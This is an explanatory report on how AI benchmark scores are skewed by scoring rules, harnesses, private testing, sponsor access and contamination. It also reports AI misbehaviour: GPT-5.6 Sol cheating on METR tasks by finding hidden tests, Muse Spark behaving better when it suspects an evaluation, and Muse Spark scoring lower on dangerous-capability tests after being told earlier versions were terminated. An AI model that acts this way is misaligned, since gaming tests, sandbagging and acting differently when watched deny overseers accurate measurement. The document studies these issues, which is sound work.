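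| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest reading is more than twenty times the lowest. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is over five years of full-time work.

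Each row has an argument for it. If the question is whether a company could give Sol a job and get it done, a hacked test is a failure. But Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, in which case the standard method of counting hacked tests as failures understates its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids treating them as either failures or successes, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting cheating as success seems the hardest to defend for a measure of software engineering, though someone worried about hacking might reasonably want to give Sol credit for finding the hidden tests.

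The time horizon is also unusually sensitive to choices like this. METR's method fits a curve of the form

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI used for DeepSeek. Suppose that a model honestly solves a quarter of the tasks of some length, honestly fails another quarter, and cheats on half. Its success rate is 25 percent if cheating counts as failure and 75 percent if it counts as success. That moves the log-odds of success by 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2. If β is 0.5 (a value picked for illustration) and the same shift applies at every length, the horizon grows by 2.2 / 0.5 = 4.4 doublings, a factor of about 21. An ordinary disagreement about pass rates becomes an enormous one about hours.

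No obvious motive explains the spread. METR has no model to sell, and it published all three readings. OpenAI had to approve the post because METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

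METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly from the long-term trend and partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR is an independent evaluator with its own tasks and method, but it still used the developer's results to reach this judgment.

Item-level records would help up to a point. If METR stored every attempt with a label for suspected cheating, anyone could calculate the horizon under whichever rule suited their purpose. But METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, and nobody can tell from stored runs what Sol would have done with different instructions.

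### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

METR had nothing to gain from a high or low number when it chose a scoring rule, but OpenAI did have something to gain from the test setup in its dispute over ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the games, deliberately used the same plain harness for every company.

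OpenAI's complaint began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score of 7.8 percent puzzled the company's staff, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

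OpenAI switched on two features from its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and "compaction" summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, mostly accepts the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. He admits that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

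When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra had to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

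| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two figures most people quote, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different rows because each is the best score on its harness. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The small differences within the adapter column probably mean little, since ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run instead of averaging several.

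There is quite a strong case that the higher score reflects a real ability. The adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra could learn about them only by playing. ARC Prize found that with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. A better memory probably could not produce that result in a model that didn't understand the rules. The human players could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. The adapter setup is also closer to what customers get from OpenAI's products.

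A model's score can depend heavily on a harness written for particular games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-made harness, scored 97.1 percent on an environment the harness was built around and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Much of the high score came from the harness designers' work.

The objection to the 99.9 percent score is that few other models have been scored in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had run on the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, about eight times Sol's score. With OpenAI's settings for both models, Astra scored 98.6 percent and Sol 38.3 percent, a ratio of about 2.6. This second comparison is still rough because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's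 from a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. Astra does far better than Sol in both comparisons, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the harness.

Rival models may gain just as much from better software. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says its general-purpose harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is accurate, a score near 100 percent doesn't distinguish Astra from a model that did much worse on the standard harness.

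ARC Prize also favors the plain harness because it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, using only the notes it chooses to keep. Outsiders can read those notes, but not the reasoning that OpenAI's software carries forward. This is a good reason to keep reporting the standard score, although a customer may not care what a general intelligence should be able to do.

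The standard harness isn't neutral either, because it can put one company at a disadvantage even if ARC Prize treats them all identically and doesn't intend to. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning may hurt them more than it hurts models trained differently. The Decoder notes a related dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of connection for OpenAI's models, which lacked features that the connection for Anthropic's models already had.

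ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, much as the proposal for two auditor-run scores per benchmark would require. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing Astra with models that have only a standard score, while the 99.9 percent score is better evidence of what Astra can do. OpenAI gave the 99.9 percent score in the opening summary of its launch post. The company had a sound technical argument for its settings and a commercial reason to prefer them, and readers can't tell from the result which mattered more.

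### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting needs no tilt in the test itself. The best-documented dispute about it concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. On the Arena's scale, ignoring ties,

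P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the models' scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51 percent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies entered many unreleased versions of a model under false names, then published a score only for the version they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the main Arena in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and 43 including the separate image ranking. Google had ten on the main Arena between January and March 2025, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

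A company that picks the best of many scores will tend to pick a lucky one. If *N* variants are equally good, and their measured scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of *e* points, the best of them will on average exceed the true value by

c_N × *e*,

where c_N is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50 (assuming that the scatter follows a normal distribution). Everything then depends on *e*. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, an image-reading system called Aya-Vision-8B, and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. The confidence intervals were about ±21 points, which implies an *e* of roughly 11. The best of 27 identical models would then come out about 22 points too high.

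LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals for the two scores overlap, so the result is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, and the 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error. But a company with many entries can benefit from this noise by choosing the highest score, so the reply doesn't really answer the criticism.

LMArena's stronger objection is that the paper overstates the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one passage that testing ten variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena answers that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to the Arena. It estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. With 3,000 votes, *e* is about 6 points, so by the formula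 the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high. For the effect of luck alone, LMArena's figure therefore looks much closer to the truth than 100 points.

Luck is only part of the effect, because a company normally enters variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues tried this with two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of a little over two standard errors, with nine models in between. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points, and the best will be about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck and will disappear with fresh votes, while the other 14 points are a real advantage with Arena voters and will remain.

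LMArena considers the lasting part a good thing because it means the Arena has helped a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the company has found the model that best suits Arena voters' tastes. Both could be right, depending on how closely those tastes match what people need from a model elsewhere, which can't be determined from Arena votes.

The two sides also disagree about whether companies had an equal opportunity to test privately. Singh and colleagues say only some companies knew they could. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many variants as it had capacity to host, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors, including both lead authors, worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

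Private testing also gives companies data. Google had received an estimated 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models combined. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

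Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena initially planned milder changes, promising to state openly that everyone may test multiple variants. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would also mark the resulting score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. The fresh votes would remove most of the luck from the score, but the public still wouldn't learn how the unreleased variants did. The programmer Simon Willison considers those results a valuable signal of how well companies are building their models.

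### What developers choose to publish

Companies also have some freedom in the figures they put in a launch announcement. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath dropped from 87.8 to 78 percent, then settled at 83. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on ExploitBench from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, using a reasoning level it doesn't sell.

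Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, offers a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. Some of the edits helped Anthropic, and OpenAI says most evaluations vary by a few percentage points anyway. The archived pages alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but a dated record of every run, including the ones OpenAI didn't use, would probably be enough.

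A company can also leave out a whole subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders report on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations from after release. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously.

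Outsiders couldn't fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, what a model cost, or how it treated the people who moderated content. In interviews, developers' staff said that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. The study compares what each side chose to report, so it can't show whether the two would get different scores on the same test. It suggests that if a shared repository accepts whatever companies submit, it will contain little about subjects with no commercial value.

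### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath raised the question of what happens when a company pays for a test that someone else writes. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, presented it in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take specialists hours or days. The first version of the paper did not mention OpenAI, which had paid for the test.

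On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, up from around 2 percent for the best previous models. On the same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the FrontierMath paper. Few people noticed until January 2025, when someone complained on the LessWrong forum that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying or who could see the problems.

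Epoch then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the questions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

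This is a serious weakness even if OpenAI kept its word, and nobody has shown that it didn't. Without training on a test, a company can still use the problems to decide which kinds of mathematics to work on next. If it has the answers, it can also check quickly whether a new prompt or tool helps. Anthropic and Google didn't have this access. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

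When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10 percent, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had reported in December. Epoch noted that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and that the two tests covered different versions of the problem set. OpenAI had also changed the model between December and April. With so many differences, the gap can't be used to estimate how much access to the problems affected OpenAI's score.

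Epoch promised to tell contributors at the outset about funding and data access, and to be more open about such partnerships. Withholding the solutions to a set of 50 problems was the more useful change. If a model did much better on problems whose solutions its developer had seen than on equally hard problems from the withheld set, that would be a warning sign. But the comparison is weak with 50 problems. At a success rate of 25 percent, the standard error on the withheld set alone is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so a 5-point boost could easily go unnoticed.

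In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. Like the faults found in the SWE-bench audits, these errors had remained in a respected benchmark for a long time. They are not evidence of favouritism, because a mistake in a problem can hurt any model. If some of the official answers were wrong, they might allow a better check for leaks than the withheld set does, because a model that gave the same wrong answers had probably seen them.

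### Sponsorship and results in drug trials

Medicine has much better data on what happens when the maker of a product pays for the test. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding.

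Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report a favourable result for the product's effectiveness (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The review's estimate for harms, 1.37, was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship affected those results (0.64 to 2.93).

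On the usual measures of quality, the sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and somewhat better at blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment. Any bias may therefore come from decisions that the standard checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak competitor or a poor dose of a good one. It may also come from leaving disappointing studies unpublished. An AI company can make very similar decisions about harnesses, rival models and benchmarks.

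The sponsored studies' conclusions also tended to match their results less closely. A shared repository of AI results could help with this, because readers could check a company's claims against its data.

The numbers don't carry over to AI. A risk ratio of 1.27 describes how often studies come out favourably, so it can't be converted into percentage points on a benchmark. The review also couldn't assign sponsors to studies at random. Manufacturers may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a product to work, in which case some of the difference would appear even if every trial were fair.

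AI evaluation differs from drug testing in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller. A drug company usually has to register a trial in advance, and a regulator may examine the data, while an AI company can run a benchmark dozens of times in private. But a false claim about a public AI model is easier to expose, because an outsider can often rerun a benchmark within days, while repeating a drug trial takes years and needs new patients. The review makes it reasonable to expect some sponsorship effect in AI but gives little idea of its size.

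### An experiment with both protocols fixed in advance

Researchers could measure the effect of the designer's choices directly. For each capability, a developer and an independent group would each write a complete protocol, including the tasks, prompts, tools, spending limits and scoring rules. They would deposit both protocols in a repository before anyone ran them. A third party would then test the same fixed versions of models from several developers under both protocols, repeat each run several times, and publish every result.

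Suppose that company A's model scores 80 under A's protocol and 70 under the independent one, while rival models average 72 and 68. A's protocol raises the rivals' scores by 4 points, so it is somewhat easier or better at drawing out what models can do. It raises the score of A's own model by 10. The difference,

(80 − 70) − (72 − 68) = 6 points,

is the extra advantage that A's model gets from a test its maker designed. Comparing A's model only with itself would have put the advantage at 10 and confused good elicitation with favouritism.

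The 6 points could mean that A chose tasks that happen to suit its model, or that it knows how to use the model properly. To help tell these apart, the experimenters could give the independent group A's prompts and tools, keep the independent tasks, and see how much of the advantage remained. They would also need to agree beforehand on how to handle cheating, or they could end up with three versions of every result, as METR did. To measure selective reporting, they could let each developer write its own launch announcement from the full results, then compare the average published score with the average of all the scores.

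ARC Prize's test of Astra comes fairly close, since it ran one model through two harnesses and published the whole table. It would come closer if ARC Prize did the same for every leading model. Rival models can't use OpenAI's adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction work through OpenAI's own service, so each would have to run with its own developer's equivalent. That would show whether OpenAI's models gain more from OpenAI's settings than rival models gain from their own developers' settings, which matters more to the parity dispute than Astra's gain alone.

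The experiment would need a fair number of models. If the advantage varied from model to model with a standard deviation of 8 points, the experimenters would need about 20 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average advantage of 5 points:

((1.96 + 0.84) × 8 / 5)² ≈ 20.

Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and several models from one company aren't fully independent cases, so even 20 models might not be enough. Cost is a smaller obstacle, though not a trivial one. ARC Prize's stated policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but the 12 Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each. At those prices, running 20 models once under each of two protocols would cost roughly $0.7 million to $2 million for this benchmark alone.

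## Whether a test can be shared and still kept secret

In that experiment, both sides would deposit their tasks in a repository before anyone ran them, and a developer who could read the repository could train its model on the tasks. Every shared test has this problem. Publishing a test lets outsiders check it for faults, as they did with SWE-bench Pro, but also lets developers train on it. A secret test is harder to train on, but everyone else has to trust its keeper to write sound items and score them fairly.

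### How test items get into training data

Developers train language models on much of the internet, so a model can learn a published test without anyone intending it. Some items were online before they became test items. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that MMLU draws on practice questions for American graduate admissions and medical licensing exams. A developer can also deliberately add test items, or material that closely resembles them, to the training data.

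Testing a model can leak the test. Companies run their proprietary models on their own servers, so an outside evaluator normally has to send them every question. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with school exams, where candidates have limited memories and rarely spread the questions widely. A company can store every question it receives, and some may end up in the training data for its next model.

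There is good evidence that leaks are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined, and a 2026 study in which contamination inflated scores more for larger models. Truong and colleagues cite a simpler check by Horace He, who gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from the programming site Codeforces. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones.

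Leaks can also distort comparisons between companies. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gave scores on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41, GPT-5.4 19 and Meta's own Muse Spark 16. Meta read the transcripts and found that the two top-scoring models seemed to recall winning solutions in some of the competitions. Meta had an obvious reason to look for such an explanation, and the report doesn't estimate how much of the gap came from recall.

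### How many sealed items it takes to detect a leak

An evaluator who keeps some items sealed can look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on the public and sealed items. Suppose that a model solves 174 of 300 public items (58 percent) and 23 of 50 sealed ones (46 percent). The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of items. With scores near 50 percent, this is

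√(0.25/300 + 0.25/50) ≈ 7.6 points.

A difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 15 points here, so the model's 12-point gap could easily be chance. With 500 sealed items, the standard error falls to about 3.7 points and the threshold to about 7, and the same gap would be clear evidence that something differs between the two sets.

These thresholds allow a lot of cheating. Suppose that a model would honestly solve a share *p* of the items, and that it has also memorised the answers to a share *m* of the public ones. Its public score rises by

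*m*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is one half, a 15-point gap means that the model has memorised 30 percent of the public answers. With 500 sealed items, the 7-point threshold corresponds to about 14 percent. A true gap exactly at the threshold would go unnoticed about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 21 points with 50 sealed items and 10 points with 500.

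A sealed set of 50, the number of solutions that Epoch withheld for FrontierMath, can therefore reveal only severe contamination. Adding public items would barely help, because the detection threshold would stay near 14 points even with an unlimited number of them. With 300 public items, the threshold can't fall below about 5.7 points, however large the sealed set is. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 770 items in each set, which is feasible for short questions but probably not for tasks that take a specialist several days to write.

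The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The best way to ensure this is to write all the items first and then decide at random which to publish. If it is too late for that, a model trained before the public items appeared can serve as a control. If it also scores 6 points higher on them, about half of the 12-point gap is probably due to difficulty. A repository that compared public and sealed scores for many models would also raise some false alarms, because about one in 40 clean models would show a significantly higher public score by chance. If the sealed items have leaked as well, the comparison may show no gap.

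A cheaper check is to write a reworded twin of each public item. Bansal and Maini mention research in which models did significantly worse on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because each twin has a partner, the evaluator can use the item-by-item method for comparing two models. If a clean model got different results on 15 percent of 300 pairs, the threshold would be

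1.96 × √(0.15/300) ≈ 4.4 points,

with no need for hundreds of entirely new problems. However, rewording can change an item's difficulty, and a model that has memorised the original may also answer the twin from memory.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that hasn't seen the test items can still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Software in Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, then changed how the emission controls worked. The engineers could write that software because the authorities had published the test procedure in detail.

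Meta had a language model read Muse Spark's reasoning on alignment tests and flag any hint that Muse Spark suspected it was being tested. Alignment tests measure behaviour such as honesty rather than ability.

| Test | Public? | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench | Yes | 898 | 35.8% |
| DeceptionBench (multi-turn) | Yes | 595 | 35.6% |
| ImpossibleBench | Yes | 100 | 12.0% |
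| AbstentionBench | Yes | 1,178 | 8.5% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Yes | 2,978 | 7.0% |
| IHEval | Yes | 9,131 | 6.8% |
| Underspecified Intent | No | 2,042 | 2.2% |
| Underlying User Intent | No | 834 | 0.4% |
| Sycophancy | No | 1,319 | 0.2% |

Meta reports in its summary that Muse Spark suspected it was being tested in 19.8 percent of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0 percent on internal ones. The detailed section gives 17.6 and 1.0 percent, and Meta doesn't explain the difference. The 17.6 percent is a simple average of the rates for the six public tests in the table, so the 100 samples of ImpossibleBench count as much as the 9,131 of IHEval. If every sample counts equally, the rates are about 9.9 percent on public benchmarks and 1.2 percent on internal ones.

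Muse Spark's responses expressed suspicion more often on the public tests under all of these calculations, but publication may not be the main reason. The highest rates by far are on the two versions of DeceptionBench, which use contrived ethical dilemmas. On tests of chemical and biological knowledge, including the public benchmark WMDP, Meta's classifier flagged at most 2.1 percent of samples. Meta suggests that the model's training data may have included material about the public tests, or that the internal tests may have looked more realistic.

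A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the result. Meta found a significant difference between suspicious and unsuspicious responses on three of 20 alignment evaluations, all of them public, and on each of those three the model did better when it suspected a test. On AbstentionBench, which checks whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the necessary information, the model correctly declined more than 80 percent of the time when suspicious and 57 percent otherwise. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the improvement, because the tests that are easiest to recognize may also be the easiest to pass.

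A model that recognises a test for a dangerous capability could score lower instead. Meta told Muse Spark that previous versions had been terminated for showing too much expertise. Its scores on chemical and biological tests then fell by about 4 points on average, while its general knowledge score stayed the same. The fall was significant on only two of six tests, and Meta found little sign of this behaviour without such pressure.

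Meta's classifier could detect the model's suspicion that it was being tested only when the model stated it. When Meta asked the models directly whether a task was part of a safety evaluation, Muse Spark identified about 43 percent of the tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 90 percent. Keeping test items secret prevents a model from memorising them, but it won't help much if the model can still recognise the questions as a test.

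### Publishing the design and hiding the items

Truong and colleagues think evaluators should publish a test's design but keep its content secret. The design is the ability the test is supposed to measure, plus the evidence that the test measures it. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules.

Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. This lets outsiders judge whether the exam is useful without seeing the live questions.

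If the rules for selecting questions are published, readers can also spot a bias that the scores alone hide. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, criticise Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Suppose that models A and B can each solve half of the possible questions, and that their successes are independent. If the organisers keep only the questions that A fails, A scores zero and B still scores 50 percent. Readers will think that B is much better unless they know the rule and can discount the comparison.

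Truong and colleagues also want to hide how item scores combine into a total. They cite economic research in which an employer tells a worker that one of two sets of weights will determine the reward, without saying which, so the worker has to spread effort across several tasks. Hiding the weights might similarly stop developers from concentrating on whatever counts most. But a keeper could then favour a model without anyone noticing, so the gain seems too small to justify the extra trust required, at least when the keeper has any stake in the result.

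Under this plan the keeper sees everything except the model's weights, and the public sees the design and the results. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer also sees the questions. Users of the test must trust the keeper's scoring and the developer's promise not to store the questions.

Evaluators already use versions of this approach on frontier models. Scale AI keeps the data for DualChem and its SEAL leaderboards private, and it bars from SEAL any model that may have seen the prompts. Truong and colleagues rate the openness of SEAL's design as low to moderate, and say that none of their five case studies fully achieves the ideal. NIST's face recognition tests come closer on secrecy, because companies submit their algorithms and NIST runs them on images it never releases. CAISI could do much the same with DeepSeek's downloadable weights. But Trask and colleagues know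 of no developer that has given an outside evaluator unprotected frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers reject any secrecy. These researchers argue that hidden items favour whoever has access to the process, and that evaluators should deal with contamination by writing new items. Stanford's HELM takes the open approach.

### When the keeper works for the developers

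A keeper may also sell to the companies it grades. Bansal and Maini note that Scale AI sells training data to developers, including OpenAI and Cohere, and ranks their models on SEAL. Such a firm has a financial reason to write tests that suit its clients. Even if it tries to be fair, its tests may resemble the training data it sold, or the same people may work on both and prefer answers written in their own style.

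Bansal and Maini simulated the last of these problems. GPT-4o stood in for the expert staff of an invented company, Alpha, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the staff of another, Beta. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained Model A on Alpha's answers and Model B on Beta's, then had both answer 805 new queries. Alpha and Beta judged the responses.

| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B |
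|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Alpha rated the two models about equal, while Beta scored the one trained on Beta's own answers clearly higher. On a scale like Chatbot Arena's, Model A led by 7 points when Alpha judged and trailed by 81 when Beta did. Neither judge had seen the test queries in advance, and any bias was unintentional.

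The experiment can't show how biased each judge was. Bansal and Maini calculate a bias of 12.9 percent for GPT-4o and 10.5 percent for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals. Nearly all the bias was Claude's if the models were equal, but all of it was GPT-4o's if Model B deserved 61 percent of the votes. A third judge with no connection to either model would have helped. The size of the effect may also differ with human judges, since language models are known to favour their own writing and a company's annotators don't all write alike.

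The general worry is still reasonable. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests and separate the staff who sell data from the staff who grade, as financial firms do. Publishing the statement is easy and worthwhile, but outsiders would find it hard to check that the staff are separated. Objective scoring, such as running code to see whether it works, would remove the influence of graders' taste in writing style, but a keeper with a conflict of interest could still choose the problems.

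### Sealed runs and a renewed stock of items

Wohnig and colleagues would reduce the need for trust by keeping items secret only while they are in use. Their system, PeerBench, works roughly as follows:

1. A contributor writes a test and a program to score it, and deposits a hash of both. The hash reveals nothing useful about the test, but if the contributor later changes a word, the hash no longer matches.
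2. The contributor puts the test to every registered model once, and records the answers and scores.
3. At least three reviewers check small random portions of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2. They see the items as images, which are harder to copy.
4. When new tests arrive, the system retires old ones and publishes them in full, with the models' answers. Anyone can then check the hash and the scoring.

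A keeper who wanted to hide scoring weights, as Truong and colleagues propose, could also commit to them with a hash. A hash can't show that the test was fair to begin with, and outsiders can look for such bias only after the keeper retires the items.

PeerBench gives more weight to tests with good reviews and reputable authors. The weight of a test is

max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100)).

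A test that reviewers rate at zero still gets a weight of 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200. The best possible test from an author with no reputation gets 1.4. An established contributor's zero-rated test would therefore count almost half as much as a newcomer's best, which seems generous. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as one option that is open to change.

The contributor sees the whole test, the reviewers see parts of it, and the developer sees the questions as soon as its model answers them. Wohnig and colleagues accept that a developer's next model could train on those questions while they are still in use. They also rely on contributors not to leak items or write them to suit a friend's model, and a dishonest contributor risks losing a deposit. PeerBench is a prototype, and the paper doesn't report a trial on frontier models.

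The PeerBench paper describes the fairest arrangement as writing the test before any of the models come out, testing them all at the same moment, and never reusing the items. PeerBench could do this at fixed intervals, but the prototype gives priority to testing each model on request. With fixed rounds, developers would have to wait for the next one because they don't coordinate their launches, and scores from different rounds would be harder to compare. Supplying enough items would also be difficult, since a monthly round with 500 fresh items would need 6,000 a year.

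Even when the test items are sealed, a developer can still choose a harness that flatters its model or withhold a bad score. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes to address these problems with a single event. Developers would freeze and submit their models beforehand, and the organisers would run every model on the same hidden tasks with the same harness, then have to release the materials afterwards. This would make selective reporting much harder, but also revive the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, in which OpenAI argued that a common harness put its models at a disadvantage.

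*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording sealed results on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite, and revealing them later. Any public list of hashes with reliable dates would serve most of the same purposes. In the paper's pilot study, language models acting as judges changed some of their scores after the blinding ended, which is a reason to hide the tested models' names from graders.

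### Hiding the items and the weights at the same time

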